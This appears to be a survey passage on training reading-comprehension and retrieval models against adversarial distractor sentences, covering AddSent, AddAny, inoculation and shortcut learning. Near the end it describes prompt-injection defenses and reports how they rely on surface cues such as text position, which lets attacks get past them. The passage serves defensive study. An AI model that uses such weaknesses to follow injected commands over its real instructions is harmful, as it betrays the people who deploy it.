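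Some distractors came from search results, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote others. Some of these mention a wrong answer only to deny it. One passage explains that, contrary to popular belief, the song "On the Road Again" did not first appear in the film *Smokey and the Bandit II*. When asked which movie has the song, Falcon-3-3B named that film, even though another passage gave the right one.

Amiraz and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 800 questions paired with the most distracting passages, and compared it with a model fine-tuned on the top search results. When none of the passages contained the answer, training on distractors raised accuracy by 3.6 to 12.1 points on four datasets. When one did, accuracy changed by −3.9 to +0.1 points. The 8B model therefore learned mainly to ignore the passages and answer from memory, and got no better at finding the right answer among distractors.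 The smaller Llama 3.2 3B improved at this by 3.3 to 5.6 points on three of the four datasets. A third of the test cases came from the same procedure as the training distractors, but Amiraz and colleagues report that the large gains when no passage contained the answer also held for the other test cases.

*PrismRAG* (Kachuee, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model as a critic. One prompt changes the names, places or dates in a correct passage, and another scores the result from 1 to 5 for how confusing it is. The program tries up to five times to reach a score of 4. It also makes the question more open, so that both passages offer a plausible answer. This could create a second valid answer, which AddSent's rules and human checks were meant to prevent.

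Kachuee and colleagues tested their model on 12 outside benchmarks that didn't use their generator. They scored it by subtracting the percentage of false answers from the percentage of correct ones. The average score rose from 78.4 to 83.8, but the score fell from 83 to 71 on FinQA, a set of financial questions, and from 93 to 89 on HotpotQA. Only a quarter of the training examples contained distractors from the generator, and the rest taught the model to plan its reasoning, so the averages don't show how much the distractors helped.

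Elaborate training may also help less as models improve. Ding, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Robust RAG*, compared training on randomly chosen search results with two methods that penalize a model for doing much worse with some documents than with others. With Llama 2 7B, the better of the two methods beat training on random results by 5.6 points of exact match, averaged over four datasets. With the newer Llama 3 8B, the same method scored 1.4 points lower than training on random results, and the other scored 4.0 points lower.

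## Testing whether robustness carries over to other distractors

Most of the gains so far come from tests that resemble the training data. To find out whether a model reads better or has only learned to recognize the inserted sentence, researchers have to vary the test. A thorough check has five steps:

1. Change one property of the distractor at a time, such as its position, its fake answer or the number of distractors. If the score drops sharply after one change, the model was relying on that property as a cue.
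2. Add a kind of distractor that comes from a different method. Distractors from a single program may share a cue that nobody thought to vary.
3. If a search against a model produced the distractors, run the search again on the retrained model. Otherwise a good score may only mean that the old distractors don't suit the new model.
4. Count how many errors lie inside the inserted sentence. This separates a model that is still distracted from one that has become less accurate in general.
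5. Measure clean accuracy and accuracy on another dataset, to see what the training cost.

### One change at a time

In *Power in Numbers*, Marcus (2024) had GPT-3.5 write five distractors for each SQuAD question by swapping its nouns. For a question about Rudyard Kipling, one distractor was "Robert Frost was an influential spokesman for oranges." Marcus then trained ELECTRA-Small, a pretrained network, on passages with zero to five of these sentences added at the end.

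Without distractors in training, the model scored 83.9 F1 on clean passages and 29.3 on passages with one distractor at the end. Training with one distractor at the end raised the score on such passages to 84.2. But the model trained this way scored only 34.4 with two distractors at the end and 24.1 with one at the start, where it did worse than the model that had never trained on distractors. All of its training passages ended in a distractor, so it had probably learned to skip the last sentence, which still left one distractor when there were two.

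The models trained on four or five distractors did much better. They scored above 75 with zero to five distractors at the end and above 70 with two to five at the start, but below 40 with a single distractor at the start. Marcus doesn't know why. The pattern would make sense if these models had learned to reject sentences at the end and also near-duplicates, such as several distractors made from one question. They would then fail to reject a single distractor at the start, because it is neither at the end nor similar to another distractor.

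If that is right, changing one property at a time isn't enough. A model tested with four distractors at the end might still score well when they move to the start, or when their number drops to one, but fail when both change. So it is worth adding a test that changes everything at once, as AddSentMod does with position and fake answers.

### Distractors from another method

Wang and Bansal varied position and fake answers, but all of their tests still build the distractor by altering the question. Si, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models*, used a wider range of attacks. They worked with RACE, a set of reading questions from examinations with four options each, and altered it in four ways:

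- **AddSent** inserts two sentences at random places. Each joins an altered version of the question to one of the wrong options.
- **Letter swaps** exchange neighboring letters in important words.
- **Extracted options** replace the wrong options with phrases from the passage.
- **Generated options** replace the wrong options with ones that a language model wrote.

They trained RoBERTa on each kind separately and on all four together, then tested every model on every kind. The scores are percentages of correct answers:

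| Training | Tested on clean passages | Tested on AddSent | Tested on letter swaps | Tested on extracted options | Tested on generated options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.7 | 62.3 | 69.4 | 48.8 | 68.9 |
| With AddSent | 82.1 | 88.0 | 67.5 | 47.0 | 66.6 |
| With letter swaps | 81.5 | 57.8 | 74.1 | 44.9 | 67.2 |
| With extracted options | 80.0 | 76.2 | 66.4 | 89.4 | 73.3 |
| With generated options | 81.1 | 65.6 | 67.2 | 60.3 | 86.5 |
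| With all four | 81.0 | 88.0 | 75.4 | 89.9 | 87.8 |

Training on AddSent raised accuracy on AddSent by 25.7 points and lowered it on everything else by 1.6 to 2.3 points. The AddSent-trained model also scored higher on AddSent (88.0) than on clean passages (82.1), which is a warning sign because misleading sentences shouldn't make questions easier. This version of AddSent puts two of the three wrong options in the passage word for word, next to wording from the question. A model that has learned to reject such options only has to choose between the remaining two.

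Si and colleagues tested for this habit by inserting the unaltered question together with the correct answer. With ordinary training, RoBERTa got 95.8% of these questions right, since the insertion gives the answer away. After AddSent training it got 19.7%, less than the 25% it would get by guessing.

Training on extracted options, which inserts no sentences, looks more encouraging in the table, since it raised accuracy on AddSent from 62.3 to 76.2. Si and colleagues suggest that the model came to rely less on matching words. But the gain could also come from a cue the two attacks share, because in both the wrong options appear word for word in the passage, and RACE's correct answers don't. A model that rejects any option it finds in the passage would do well on both. Training on AddSent didn't help with extracted options, perhaps because it taught a narrower rule about options next to the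 question's wording. Inserting the correct answer into the passage would help show which explanation is right, but Si and colleagues report that test only for models trained on ordinary data, on AddSent or on all four attacks.

Distractors built by different methods can also share a more obvious cue, such as their position in the passage. *TASA* (2022) builds its distractor from the sentence that contains the answer, changing the names and the answer but keeping the words that match the question. It also replaces some words in the real answer sentence with synonyms. Training BERT on a suitable proportion of these examples improved its scores on AddSent too. But TASA and AddSent both put the distractor at the end of the passage, so some of the gain may come from BERT learning where the distractor appears.

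A new test also needs a check that the original answers are still correct. People who read a sample of TASA's examples judged that the original answer was still correct in only 79% of them, so a model that reads perfectly would lose points on the rest.

### Training without inserted sentences

A model trained on data without inserted sentences can't learn to recognize them by cues like their position or familiar fake answers. If this training makes the model more robust to distractors, the improvement must have another cause.

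Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020), in *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, altered the question rather than the passage. In one example, the passage describes how the Spanish captured Fort Caroline and renamed it San Mateo. Asked what Fort Caroline was renamed to, BERT-large answered "San Mateo" with 98% probability. When they replaced "Fort Caroline" in the question with "Robert Oppenheimer", the probability of that answer rose to 99%. They call this undersensitivity, which is much the same fault as overstability, except that the change is in the question.

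After questions with swapped names were added to the training data, with "no answer" as the correct response, BERT-large's F1 rose from 66.0 to 70.3 on AddSent and from 74.9 to 76.5 on AddOneSent. Exact match on AddOneSent rose by only 0.1. The model's score on ordinary SQuAD 2.0 questions also rose by 0.7, so a small part of the gains may be general improvement.

These gains are far smaller than the 20 to 35 points that training on distractors often adds to AddSent scores. They are better evidence of careful reading, though, because the model had to detect that the names in the question and the passage didn't match. But AddSent also mostly swaps names, so the gains may not extend to distractors that change something else.

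### Fixed attacks and fresh searches

A search such as AddAny produces text that misleads one particular model. Jia and Liang tested how well that text works on other models by trying each model's AddAny sequences on all four of their main networks. None of these networks had trained on distractors. The table gives F1:

| Search run against | Tested on Match-LSTM | Tested on Match-LSTM ensemble | Tested on BiDAF | Tested on BiDAF ensemble |
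|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match-LSTM | 7.6 | 54.1 | 57.1 | 60.9 |
| Match-LSTM ensemble | 44.9 | 11.7 | 50.4 | 54.8 |
| BiDAF | 58.4 | 60.5 | 4.8 | 46.4 |
| BiDAF ensemble | 48.8 | 51.1 | 25.0 | 2.7 |
| No attack | 71.4 | 75.4 | 75.5 | 80.0 |

F1 averaged 6.7 on the model that the search targeted and 51.0 on the other three, so the sequences lost almost two thirds of their effect on a different model. The attack weakened considerably even between a single BiDAF network and an ensemble of the same design.

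Retraining also produces a different model. If its score on old AddAny sequences rises from 7 to 50, the training may have achieved nothing, because a different model without the defense could score as well. High scores on the old sequences are evidence of robustness only if the retrained model clearly beats undefended models on them, and even then new sequences might still work against it.

AddSent sentences lose much less of their effect when used against a different network. Jia and Liang's networks averaged 31.3 on the AddSent sentences chosen against them and 36.1 on those chosen against another network, so the sentences kept 89% of their effect. AddSent exploits word matching, a weakness that all four networks share, and its search only chooses among a few versions of each sentence. A fixed set of AddSent sentences is therefore a reasonable test of a retrained model.

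Welbl and colleagues found a similar contrast when they searched for altered questions. When they took the questions for which a search against RoBERTa had succeeded and searched again against BERT, the new search succeeded on 90.7% of them. The alterations found for RoBERTa worked on BERT in only 17.5% of cases. Testing BERT with only those alterations would have made it look far more robust than it was.

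Welbl and colleagues also repeated the search on their retrained models, using names that had not appeared in the altered training questions. The search succeeded on 51.7% of questions after ordinary training, 20.7% after training on randomly altered questions, and 23.8% after training on alterations that the search itself had found. With the names used in training, the figures were 54.7%, 18.9% and 28.3%. The protection therefore wasn't limited to familiar names. Random alterations protected better than searched ones in both tests, which they take as a hint that the model had overfitted to the search.

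### Where the errors are

If most of the remaining wrong answers come from the distractor, the model is still being misled in the same way. If they come from all over the passage, the training may have caused a different problem, such as teaching the model to avoid a sentence that contains the real answer. Only questions that the model answers correctly on the unaltered passage should count, because the distractor didn't cause its errors on the others.

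This count misses a kind of failure when the model can decline to answer. Tran, Do and colleagues (2023), in *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension*, trained three networks on the original SQuAD and on SQuAD 2.0, with its unanswerable questions. They then added distractors to passages with answerable questions. For RoBERTa, the outcomes were:

| Outcome, as a share of all questions | Trained on SQuAD | Trained on SQuAD 2.0 |
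|---|---|---|
| Wrong even without the distractor | 8.0% | 14.5% |
| Right, then a wrong answer | 24.5% | 8.0% |
| Right, then declined to answer | – | 20.5% |
| Right both times | 67.7% | 57.1% |

After training on SQuAD 2.0, the distractor caused more failures than before, 28.5% instead of 24.5%, because the model often declined to answer when the correct answer was still in the passage. Counting only wrong answers would leave out these cases and suggest that the training had removed two thirds of the distractor's effect.

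Tran and colleagues then prevented the models from declining to answer. RoBERTa's F1 with distractors rose from 58.0 to 75.1, above the 70.5 of the version trained on the original SQuAD. BERT and SpanBERT, a related network, also beat their counterparts, by 5.8 and 7.2 points. So training on unanswerable questions had helped all three models reject the fake answer, but they had often declined to answer instead of giving the right one. Preventing a model from declining only works when every question has an answer, which a user often can't know in advance.

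### Inoculation by fine-tuning

A poor score on a distractor test may come from a gap in the training data or from a limit of the network. To tell these apart, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, take a trained model and continue its training on a small number of examples from the difficult test's own training portion. They then measure it on held-out examples of both the original and the difficult data. Three outcomes are possible:

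- The model does well on both. The original training data probably lacked variety, and the network had no trouble learning what was missing.
- Neither score changes. The network probably can't handle this kind of example, at least with so little extra data.
- The score on the original data falls, whatever happens to the other. The two datasets conflict in some way, for example because one has a cue that the other lacks.

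All three outcomes occurred in their experiments. Several of these involve natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Adding the words "and true is true" to the second sentence lowered accuracy, but fine-tuning on 100 such examples closed over 90% of the gap between altered and original examples for one network, without reducing its accuracy on the originals. Fine-tuning on misspelled sentences hardly changed accuracy on either the misspelled or the original examples.

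A test of numerical reasoning produced the third outcome. Fine-tuning on 100 examples closed the whole gap for one network but substantially lowered its accuracy on the original test. A network is unlikely to learn arithmetic from 100 examples, so Liu, Schwartz and Smith looked for a simpler explanation. They found that three rules, based on whether a sentence contains "more than" or "less than", give the right answer for 82% of the numerical test examples.

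SQuAD with distractors also produced the third outcome. Fine-tuning BiDAF on 400 examples closed over 60% of the gap but reduced its clean accuracy by about 7%. QANet showed the same pattern. Liu, Schwartz and Smith think the models probably exploited the fact that the distractor always came last.

The clean loss fits this explanation. Jia and Liang's BiDAF, which also trained on all the original passages, had lost only 0.7 points.

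Liu, Schwartz and Smith tried several learning rates and reported the one that scored best on the difficult test, which may also make the gap look slightly smaller than it is. More importantly, inoculation uses the same kind of distractor for training and testing, so even closing the gap completely wouldn't show that the robustness transfers to other kinds.

### Shuffling the sentences

Chen and Tanrikulu (2024), in *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation*, tested the position explanation directly. They inoculated ELECTRA-Small with AddOneSent examples, then tested it on the same passages with their sentences in random order. They compared three ways of choosing the fine-tuning examples, including standard inoculation, which samples randomly from the whole set, so some passages have no distractor, and a version that uses only passages with distractors.

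The third version, which they call cartographic inoculation, selects ambiguous examples. Chen and Tanrikulu trained a model on the distractor set for five rounds, recorded its F1 on each example after every round, and kept the examples whose scores varied most. These are the F1 scores:

| Fine-tuning | SQuAD | Distractor set | Distractor set, shuffled | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3 | 71.0 | 69.1 | 49.8 |
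| Standard, 700 examples | 84.2 | 81.3 | 73.9 | 48.0 |
| Distractors only, 700 examples | 83.3 | 82.1 | 75.7 | 45.4 |
| Ambiguous examples, 500 | 83.6 | 83.4 | 76.0 | 46.9 |

Standard inoculation raised F1 by 10.3 points on the original order and by 4.9, a little under half as much, on the shuffled order. The distractor's position alone can't explain the 4.9-point gain. In a passage of five sentences plus a distractor, the distractor would still be last about one time in six after shuffling, so a model that had only learned to ignore the last sentence would gain less than two points.

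The rest of the gain may still come from cues, because shuffling doesn't change the fake answers. Shuffling also breaks references between sentences, which may be why the model without fine-tuning lost 2.0 points. Comparing gains instead of raw scores largely corrects for this if shuffling lowers each model's score by a similar amount.

More seriously, the fine-tuning and test examples seem to overlap. The set has 1,787 examples, 728 of them with distractors. Chen and Tanrikulu fine-tuned on up to 700 examples from this set and describe no held-out portion. If they tested on the full set, the distractors-only model had already trained on 96% of the distractors in its test. The shuffled version would have the same problem, because its questions and answers are the same.

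The results on passages without distractors also suggest that the fine-tuning and test questions overlap. The model trained on ambiguous examples scored 3 points higher in exact match on these passages, but 2.8 points lower on SQuAD as a whole. Having seen some of the test questions during fine-tuning would explain the difference, though a few passages with distractors may have been misclassified as having none. The gains in the table are therefore probably too high, but it is hard to say by how much.

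Chen and Tanrikulu conclude that choosing ambiguous examples gives better results than either alternative, with smaller losses on other data. Their scores support only part of this. The method gained 12.4 points on the distractor set and 7.0 after shuffling, the largest gains of the three. But it lost 2.7 points on SQuAD and 2.9 on TriviaQA, more than the 2.1 and 1.8 lost with standard inoculation. Only training on distractors alone led to larger losses.

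TriviaQA is a useful check because its questions and texts come from other sources. A larger drop in performance there than on SQuAD suggests that the model has become more specialized. To measure robustness itself on other datasets, Tran and colleagues added distractors to five, including TriviaQA and NewsQA, and found that the models trained on SQuAD 2.0 kept their advantage on all five.

### Averages and drops

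Several tests produce several scores, and it is tempting to combine them. *Towards Robust Extractive Question Answering Models* (2024) measures robustness as the drop from the clean score, averaged over all attacks:

Δ = (1/n) Σ (clean score − score under attack i),

where n is the number of attacks and a smaller Δ means a more robust model. This makes models easy to compare, but it can mislead in two ways.

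A model can lose fewer points to distractors because its clean score, measured without them, is lower. When Tran and colleagues let BERT decline to answer, distractors lowered its score by 23.2 points to 55.2 after training on SQuAD 2.0, and by 24.6 points to 63.8 after training on the original SQuAD. The drop was smaller after SQuAD 2.0 training only because the clean score was ten points lower.

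An average score can also rise when robustness doesn't transfer. After AddSent training, the average of Si and colleagues' five scores rose from 66.6 to 70.2, although four of the five fell. Reporting every score, with the average only as a summary, is safer.

### Reading a table of results

Suppose a team trains a network, model C, on passages that end with one distractor, built by swapping the question's names and adding a fake answer from a fixed list. Models A and B have the same design but were trained only on ordinary passages, from different random starting points. All F1 scores below are invented.

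| Test | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean passages | 90 | 90 | 89 |
| Distractor as in training | 60 | 61 | 86 |
| Moved to the start | 60 | 60 | 80 |
| New fake answers | 60 | 61 | 84 |
| Moved to the start, with new fake answers | 60 | 60 | 70 |
| Names kept, verb changed | 62 | 62 | 66 |
| AddAny sequences found for A | 8 | 45 | 80 |
| AddAny, new search for each model | 8 | 9 | 25 |
| Another dataset, clean passages | 60 | 60 | 57 |

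The scores of A and B differ by at most one point, except on the AddAny sequences found for A. C's one-point loss on clean passages could therefore be chance, but its three-point loss on the other dataset probably isn't.

C regained 26 of the 30 points that A lost on the kind of distractor C was trained on. Moving the distractor lowered C's score by 6 points and changing the fake answers lowered it by 2, so neither cue seems to matter much on its own. Changing both together lowered it by 16, twice the sum of the separate losses. C can evidently use either cue when the other is missing, so its score drops sharply only when both are. Even then, it scored 10 points higher than A, so it had learned something besides these two cues.

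C's advantage over A probably depends on names. When the distractor kept every name and changed only the verb, C scored just 4 points higher than A. The team should check how many of C's new wrong answers on this test come from the distractor. If nine in ten do, C still chooses sentences because their words match the question's.

On the AddAny sequences found for A, the score rose from 8 to 80, apparently the largest improvement. More than half of that rise comes from testing a different model, since B scored 45 on the same sequences without any training on distractors. When the team ran the search again, C scored 25, only 16 points above B.

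Placing the distractors at random and varying the fake answers would probably remove the two cues with little extra work. The team would need new training examples for distractors that keep the names, and it should leave at least one other kind of distractor out of training for the next test.

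## Why models learn to spot the distractor instead of reading the question

Training measures whether a model gives the right answer, not how it finds it. The tendency to learn cues follows from this in four steps:

1. Training changes the network in whatever way lowers its error on the training examples. Any rule that separates distractors from real answers does this, whether or not it involves the meaning of the question.
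2. If the distractor always comes last, or always names Jeff Dean, several such rules work equally well on the training data.
3. Some rules are easier to learn than others. "Skip the last sentence" works the same way in every passage. To compare meanings, the network has to match each name, date and verb in the question with its counterpart in the sentence, and learn which differences matter.
4. Once an easy rule has removed most of the errors, few examples remain that would push the network towards a better one.

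### A worked case

Suppose a training set has 1,000 passages (all numbers here are invented). Half of them end with a distractor. In the other 500, the answer is in the last sentence 75 times (15%). Every distractor closely mirrors the wording of the question, as does one in five of the sentences that contain the right answer. A model that only matches words picks the distractor in 300 of the 500 passages that have one and answers the other 700 questions correctly.

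The rule "never answer from the last sentence" avoids all 300 errors but gets the 75 ordinary questions wrong. The rule "reject a last sentence that closely mirrors the question" gets only 15 of those wrong. A network that compared meanings perfectly would make no errors, but networks learn gradually. Suppose a partly trained network is still misled by 60 of the 300 distractors that used to mislead it, and rejects the right sentence in another 20 passages (2%). It then makes 80 errors, more than either rule, so at this stage training favors the shortcuts.

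The table also shows the errors after training on passages with the distractor in a random position, and the errors on a new test of 1,000 passages that all begin with a distractor.

| Rule | Training, distractor last | Training, random place | New test, distractor first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match words only | 300 | 300 | 600 |
| Never answer from the last sentence | 75 | 350 | 660 |
| Reject a last sentence that mirrors the question | 15 | 270 | 612 |
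| Reject any sentence that mirrors the question | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Partly learned comparison | 80 | 80 | 140 |
| Perfect comparison | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Random placement makes the last-sentence rules less effective. If each passage has five original sentences, the distractor comes last one time in six, so never answering from the last sentence prevents only 50 of the 300 errors. The rule still gets the 75 ordinary questions wrong, plus about 25 in altered passages where the right answer is now in the last sentence. The total rises to about 350, more than with no rule. The partly learned comparison now produces fewer errors than every shortcut in the table.

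On the new test, a model that ignores the last sentence does worse than one with no adversarial training, as happened with Marcus's ELECTRA-Small.

The table leaves out a simple rule that works even when the distractor is placed at random: reject a sentence that repeats most of the question but lacks one of its names.

### What reading models learn first

Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, tested part of the third step. They trained BERT and RoBERTa on questions that could be answered correctly with any of three shortcuts: taking the answer from the first sentence, taking it from the sentence that shares the longest run of words with the question, or taking the only phrase of the right type. They then tested the models on questions where only one shortcut works. On both SQuAD and Natural Questions, the models scored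 highest where only the first-sentence shortcut worked, and they gained most of that skill within the first few hundred training steps. They also partly learned the other two shortcuts.

To measure how easy each shortcut is to learn, Shinoda and colleagues computed a description length,

L = Σ −log₂ p(yₙ | xₙ),

where p is the probability that a network gives to the correct answer yₙ for example xₙ, after training only on earlier portions of the data. A network that learns fast soon gives the right answers a high probability, which keeps the sum small. For BERT on Natural Questions, the sum was 6.3 kilobits when only position worked, 12.2 when only word matching did and 11.8 when only type matching did. On SQuAD the three were much closer (4.7, 4.9 and 5.8), and RoBERTa found word matching easier than position. Position is therefore often the easiest shortcut, but not always.

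None of these shortcuts compares meanings, so the experiment only ranks them against each other. *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?* (2021) bears on the fourth step, using synthetic data that marked which questions had a shortcut solution. Models learned to answer those questions before the more challenging ones, and a high share of shortcut questions hindered the learning of harder skills later in training.

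Shinoda and colleagues also varied the share of training questions on which a shortcut fails. BERT did equally well on answers inside and outside the first sentence when 70% of the training answers lay outside it. For word matching and type matching, a performance gap remained at almost every share. The position shortcut thus seems easy to learn but also fairly easy to remove, which helps explain why random placement works so well. Word matching is much harder to remove, though some of its gap may arise because an answer sentence that doesn't resemble the question is harder for any reader to find.

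### Unlearning a bad rule without learning a better one

Training on distractors shows a network that a sentence can resemble the question without answering it. The network might then rely less on resemblance without learning what to look for instead. Jha, Lovering and Pavlick (2020) tested this possibility in *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?*, using an artificial task in which they controlled both the easy rule and the correct one.

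The task is to label sequences of ten numbers. The correct label is 1 if the sequence has a certain "strong" feature and 0 if it doesn't. Jha and colleagues tried four strong features, from easy to hard for their network:

- The sequence contains the number 1.
- It begins with the same number twice.
- Its first and last numbers are equal.
- It has two equal numbers next to each other anywhere.

The "weak" feature is always the presence of the number 2. In the 200,000 original training sequences, the two features were either both present or both absent, so checking for a 2 always gave the right label. Jha and colleagues then added two kinds of counterexample, up to 100,000 of each. Weak-only sequences contain a 2 but lack the strong feature, and are labeled 0. Strong-only sequences have the strong feature but no 2, and are labeled 1. The team trained 1,191 networks in total.

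In question answering, the weak feature would be resemblance to the question, and the strong feature would be answering it. A distractor is then a weak-only example, since it resembles the question without answering it. A strong-only example would be an answer sentence that shares hardly any words with the question, and distractor training adds none of these. Jha and colleagues note that most practical work on augmentation relies on weak-only examples because templates can produce them, while strong-only examples tend to require human effort.

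The number of counterexamples needed depended heavily on the strong feature. When it was the presence of a 1, ten weak-only sequences were enough alongside 100,000 sequences containing both features. When it was a pair of equal neighbors, 100,000 weak-only sequences were not enough. The networks stopped relying on the 2, but they didn't use the strong feature reliably unless the data also had many strong-only sequences.

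Across all the networks, adding weak-only examples to the training data raised accuracy on weak-only tests but had no significant effect on strong-only ones. For the two hardest features, networks trained with weak-only examples reached perfect accuracy on every other kind of sequence but never high accuracy on strong-only sequences. A test made only of distractors would not reveal this failure, because all its cases are weak-only.

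Adding a small number of counterexamples sometimes did harm. With up to about 2,000 of them, or 1% of the original data, the networks mostly swapped one rule about the number 2 for another. For example, after seeing some strong-only sequences, they began to label sequences without a 2 as 1, which was wrong for every sequence with neither feature. Jha and colleagues kept the original set at one size, so they couldn't tell whether the proportion of counterexamples or the absolute number mattered. If the proportion matters, the distractor studies were well above this level, because they altered 20% or more of their data.

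In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) extended the idea from a small network with no pretraining to pretrained models. They found that a feature's influence on a model can be predicted from how easily a simple classifier can extract it after pretraining and how much evidence the fine-tuning data give for it. If this holds for distractors, a model like Llama 3.1 8B, whose activations already distinguish antonyms from other word pairs, should learn more from the same training data than a network that starts from GloVe vectors.

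### Which kinds of variety carry over

Making counterexamples more varied may help where adding more of the same kind doesn't. *Diversify Your Datasets* (Rozen, Shwartz et al., 2019) tested this with BERT on two natural language inference skills. One is recognizing that "lend Italy some land" means the same as "lend some land to Italy". The other is reasoning about quantities, for example that a marriage that lasted more than 7 years also lasted more than 2.

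BERT scored 84.7% on the large general inference dataset it was trained on, but only 50.8% on the "lend" pairs, which had two possible labels, and 39.8% on the number pairs, which had three. Fine-tuning on examples of each skill largely fixed both problems, although fixing the second required 10,000 examples or more. By Liu, Schwartz and Smith's inoculation test, this would mean that the original data had simply lacked such examples.

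Rozen and colleagues then changed one property at a time between training and test:

| Change | "Lend" pairs | Number pairs |
|---|---|---|
| From simple to complex sentences | Clearly worse than after training on complex sentences | Little loss after 3,000 examples |
| To a verb not used in training | Little loss | – |
| To a different range of numbers | – | Below 70% even after 20,000 examples |

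The result in the last row contradicts the earlier conclusion about numbers. BERT trained on numbers from 30 to 49 did well when tested on the same range, but not on numbers from 60 to 79 or from 200 to 299. Rozen and colleagues suggest that it had mostly memorized the order of particular pairs of numbers. A new verb caused little trouble, but BERT needed complex sentences in training to handle "lend" pairs in complex sentences. It would have been hard to guess in advance which kinds of variety the training data needed. This is a reason to doubt that training on distractors with thousands of different names will help when a distractor changes a verb.

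Careful editing doesn't guarantee better training data either. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) trained RoBERTa on 8,300 inference examples. Crowdworkers had made most of them by changing an existing example just enough to change its label. The model did no better on text from other sources than it did after training on 8,300 ordinary examples, and it did worse on a test with added negations. The edited set was less varied, with only about 70% as many distinct two- to four-word phrases.

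Jha and colleagues used sequences of numbers, and the other two teams used pairs of sentences. Their results make it more plausible that models rely on easily detected cues, but none of the three teams tested this explanation on passages with distractors.

### Training on questions without an answer

Tran and colleagues tested reading models, and their results partly support the more optimistic view. A model has to notice small differences between the question and the passage to reject SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions, just as it must to reject a distractor. But SQuAD 2.0's training passages contain no inserted sentence that the model could learn to spot instead.

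When Tran and colleagues prevented the models from declining to answer, training on SQuAD 2.0 instead of the original SQuAD raised F1 on passages with distractors by about 5 to 7 points. On clean passages, the two versions of each model scored within 0.2 points of each other, so general improvement can't explain the gain.

On the five other datasets, the models trained on SQuAD 2.0 averaged 42.3 with distractors, compared with 39.3 for the other models, although their accuracy without distractors was slightly lower. On HotpotQA, they lost fewer points when the distractor was added but still scored lower than the other models, because their accuracy without it was 6.5 points worse.

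Training on unanswerable questions, however, seems to have created its own shortcut. Tran and colleagues suspected that the models find the sentence most similar to the question and predict from that sentence alone whether an answer exists. They tested this by inserting a sentence that repeats the question's wording but puts "not" before an adjective. For a question about which choice is typically left independent, they added that the "base64 choice" is left "not independent". F1 fell by 57 to 61 points. On 38 to 45% of the questions, the models switched from the right answer to no answer, although the right answer was still in the passage.

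This last test covered only models trained on SQuAD 2.0, which is larger than the original SQuAD and adds unanswerable questions. Without a comparison to models trained on an equal amount of other data, the test doesn't show how much of the drop came from the unanswerable questions. Even so, the main experiment is good evidence that training can reduce a distractor's effect without teaching the model to recognize inserted sentences.

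### Comparing meanings or using an untested cue

Wang and Bansal's network may have learned from AddSentDiverse to compare the question with each sentence, or it may have learned a cue that all four of their adversarial tests share, such as a missing name.

The scores held up when the distractors' position and fake answers changed, which rules out the two most obvious cues and supports the comparison explanation. Tran and colleagues' results also show that some robustness can develop without any distractors to recognize.

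The gains shrink when distractors are constructed differently, which suggests that models learn a cue. The same training barely helped on Liu, Liu and colleagues' two prose test sets, and Majumder and colleagues' name count did well on AddSent without comparing meanings. Most of the distractors that still misled Wang and Bansal's best network had swapped names, which is evidence against a pure name check because a reliable one would have caught them. The most likely explanation is that models make an imperfect comparison, based mainly on names and other words that distractors usually change.

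A test could separate the two by breaking the link between names and answers. Take the question "What city did Tesla move to in 1880?" and a passage that contains these two sentences:

- "Tesla left the city of Lisbon in 1880."
- "That same year, the young inventor settled in Prague."

The first sentence keeps the name and date but doesn't answer the question, while the second answers it without repeating either. A model that compares meanings would choose Prague, from the second sentence. One that rejects sentences with missing names would choose Lisbon, from the first. If the trained model kept most of its advantage over an untrained model of the same design on many such passages, that would be strong evidence that it compares meanings. If the advantage disappeared, the model had probably been relying on names. The second sentence matters as much as the first because it supplies the strong-only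 case on which Jha and colleagues' networks failed.

### The same problem in current language models

The same ambiguity arises in defenses against prompt injection, in which text from a user or a web page tries to override a language model's instructions. A defended model may have learned whose instructions to follow, or only what attacks look like. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, moved the suspicious text to distinguish these possibilities. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on such a defense and added a command to ignore its restrictions. The model refused the request 99.8% of the time when the command came from the user and 99.2% when it came from the system prompt, the trusted text that sets the rules. Without this fine-tuning, it refused 100% and 74% of the time, respectively. The defense had made the model less sensitive to the source of the command.

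Wang, Jiang and colleagues then trained Llama 3 8B to treat user text only as data. When they swapped the contents of the system prompt and the user's message, the answers hardly changed, so the model was apparently relying on the type of task. They added swapped examples to the training data, which raised its success rate against one set of attacks from 33% to 96%. But the model learned a new shortcut, treating whatever came first as its instructions. On a password task, adding a few harmless sentences at the start cut its success rate from 100% to below 50%.

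More examples reduced this problem too, but Wang, Jiang and colleagues expect that fixing one shortcut at a time will keep exposing others. They preferred to strengthen the real difference between system text and user text by leaving a large gap between their position numbers in the network's input. Without the exchanged examples, this raised success on the same attacks from 33% to 62%. Wang and Bansal's antonym indicators similarly gave the network information it needed for the right rule.

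Position was again the strongest cue in a more recent study. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) put two harmless exam questions in one prompt. Llama 3 with a defense called StruQ refused 6% of the first questions and 90% of the second. Without the defense, it refused 0.5% and 4%. Words common in attacks had a smaller and less consistent effect on the fine-tuned models, which refused between 0 and 16% of harmless prompts containing such words, while the undefended models refused 3 to 7%.

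*Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) proposes a remedy that needs no retraining. A second model rewrites each input so that the shortcut points to a different answer, and the method takes a weighted average of the original model's predictions on the rewritten versions. Its best version performs almost as well as fine-tuning on data in which the shortcut no longer predicts the answer. Both approaches work only on a shortcut that someone has already identified.

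## Training current language models to ignore irrelevant text

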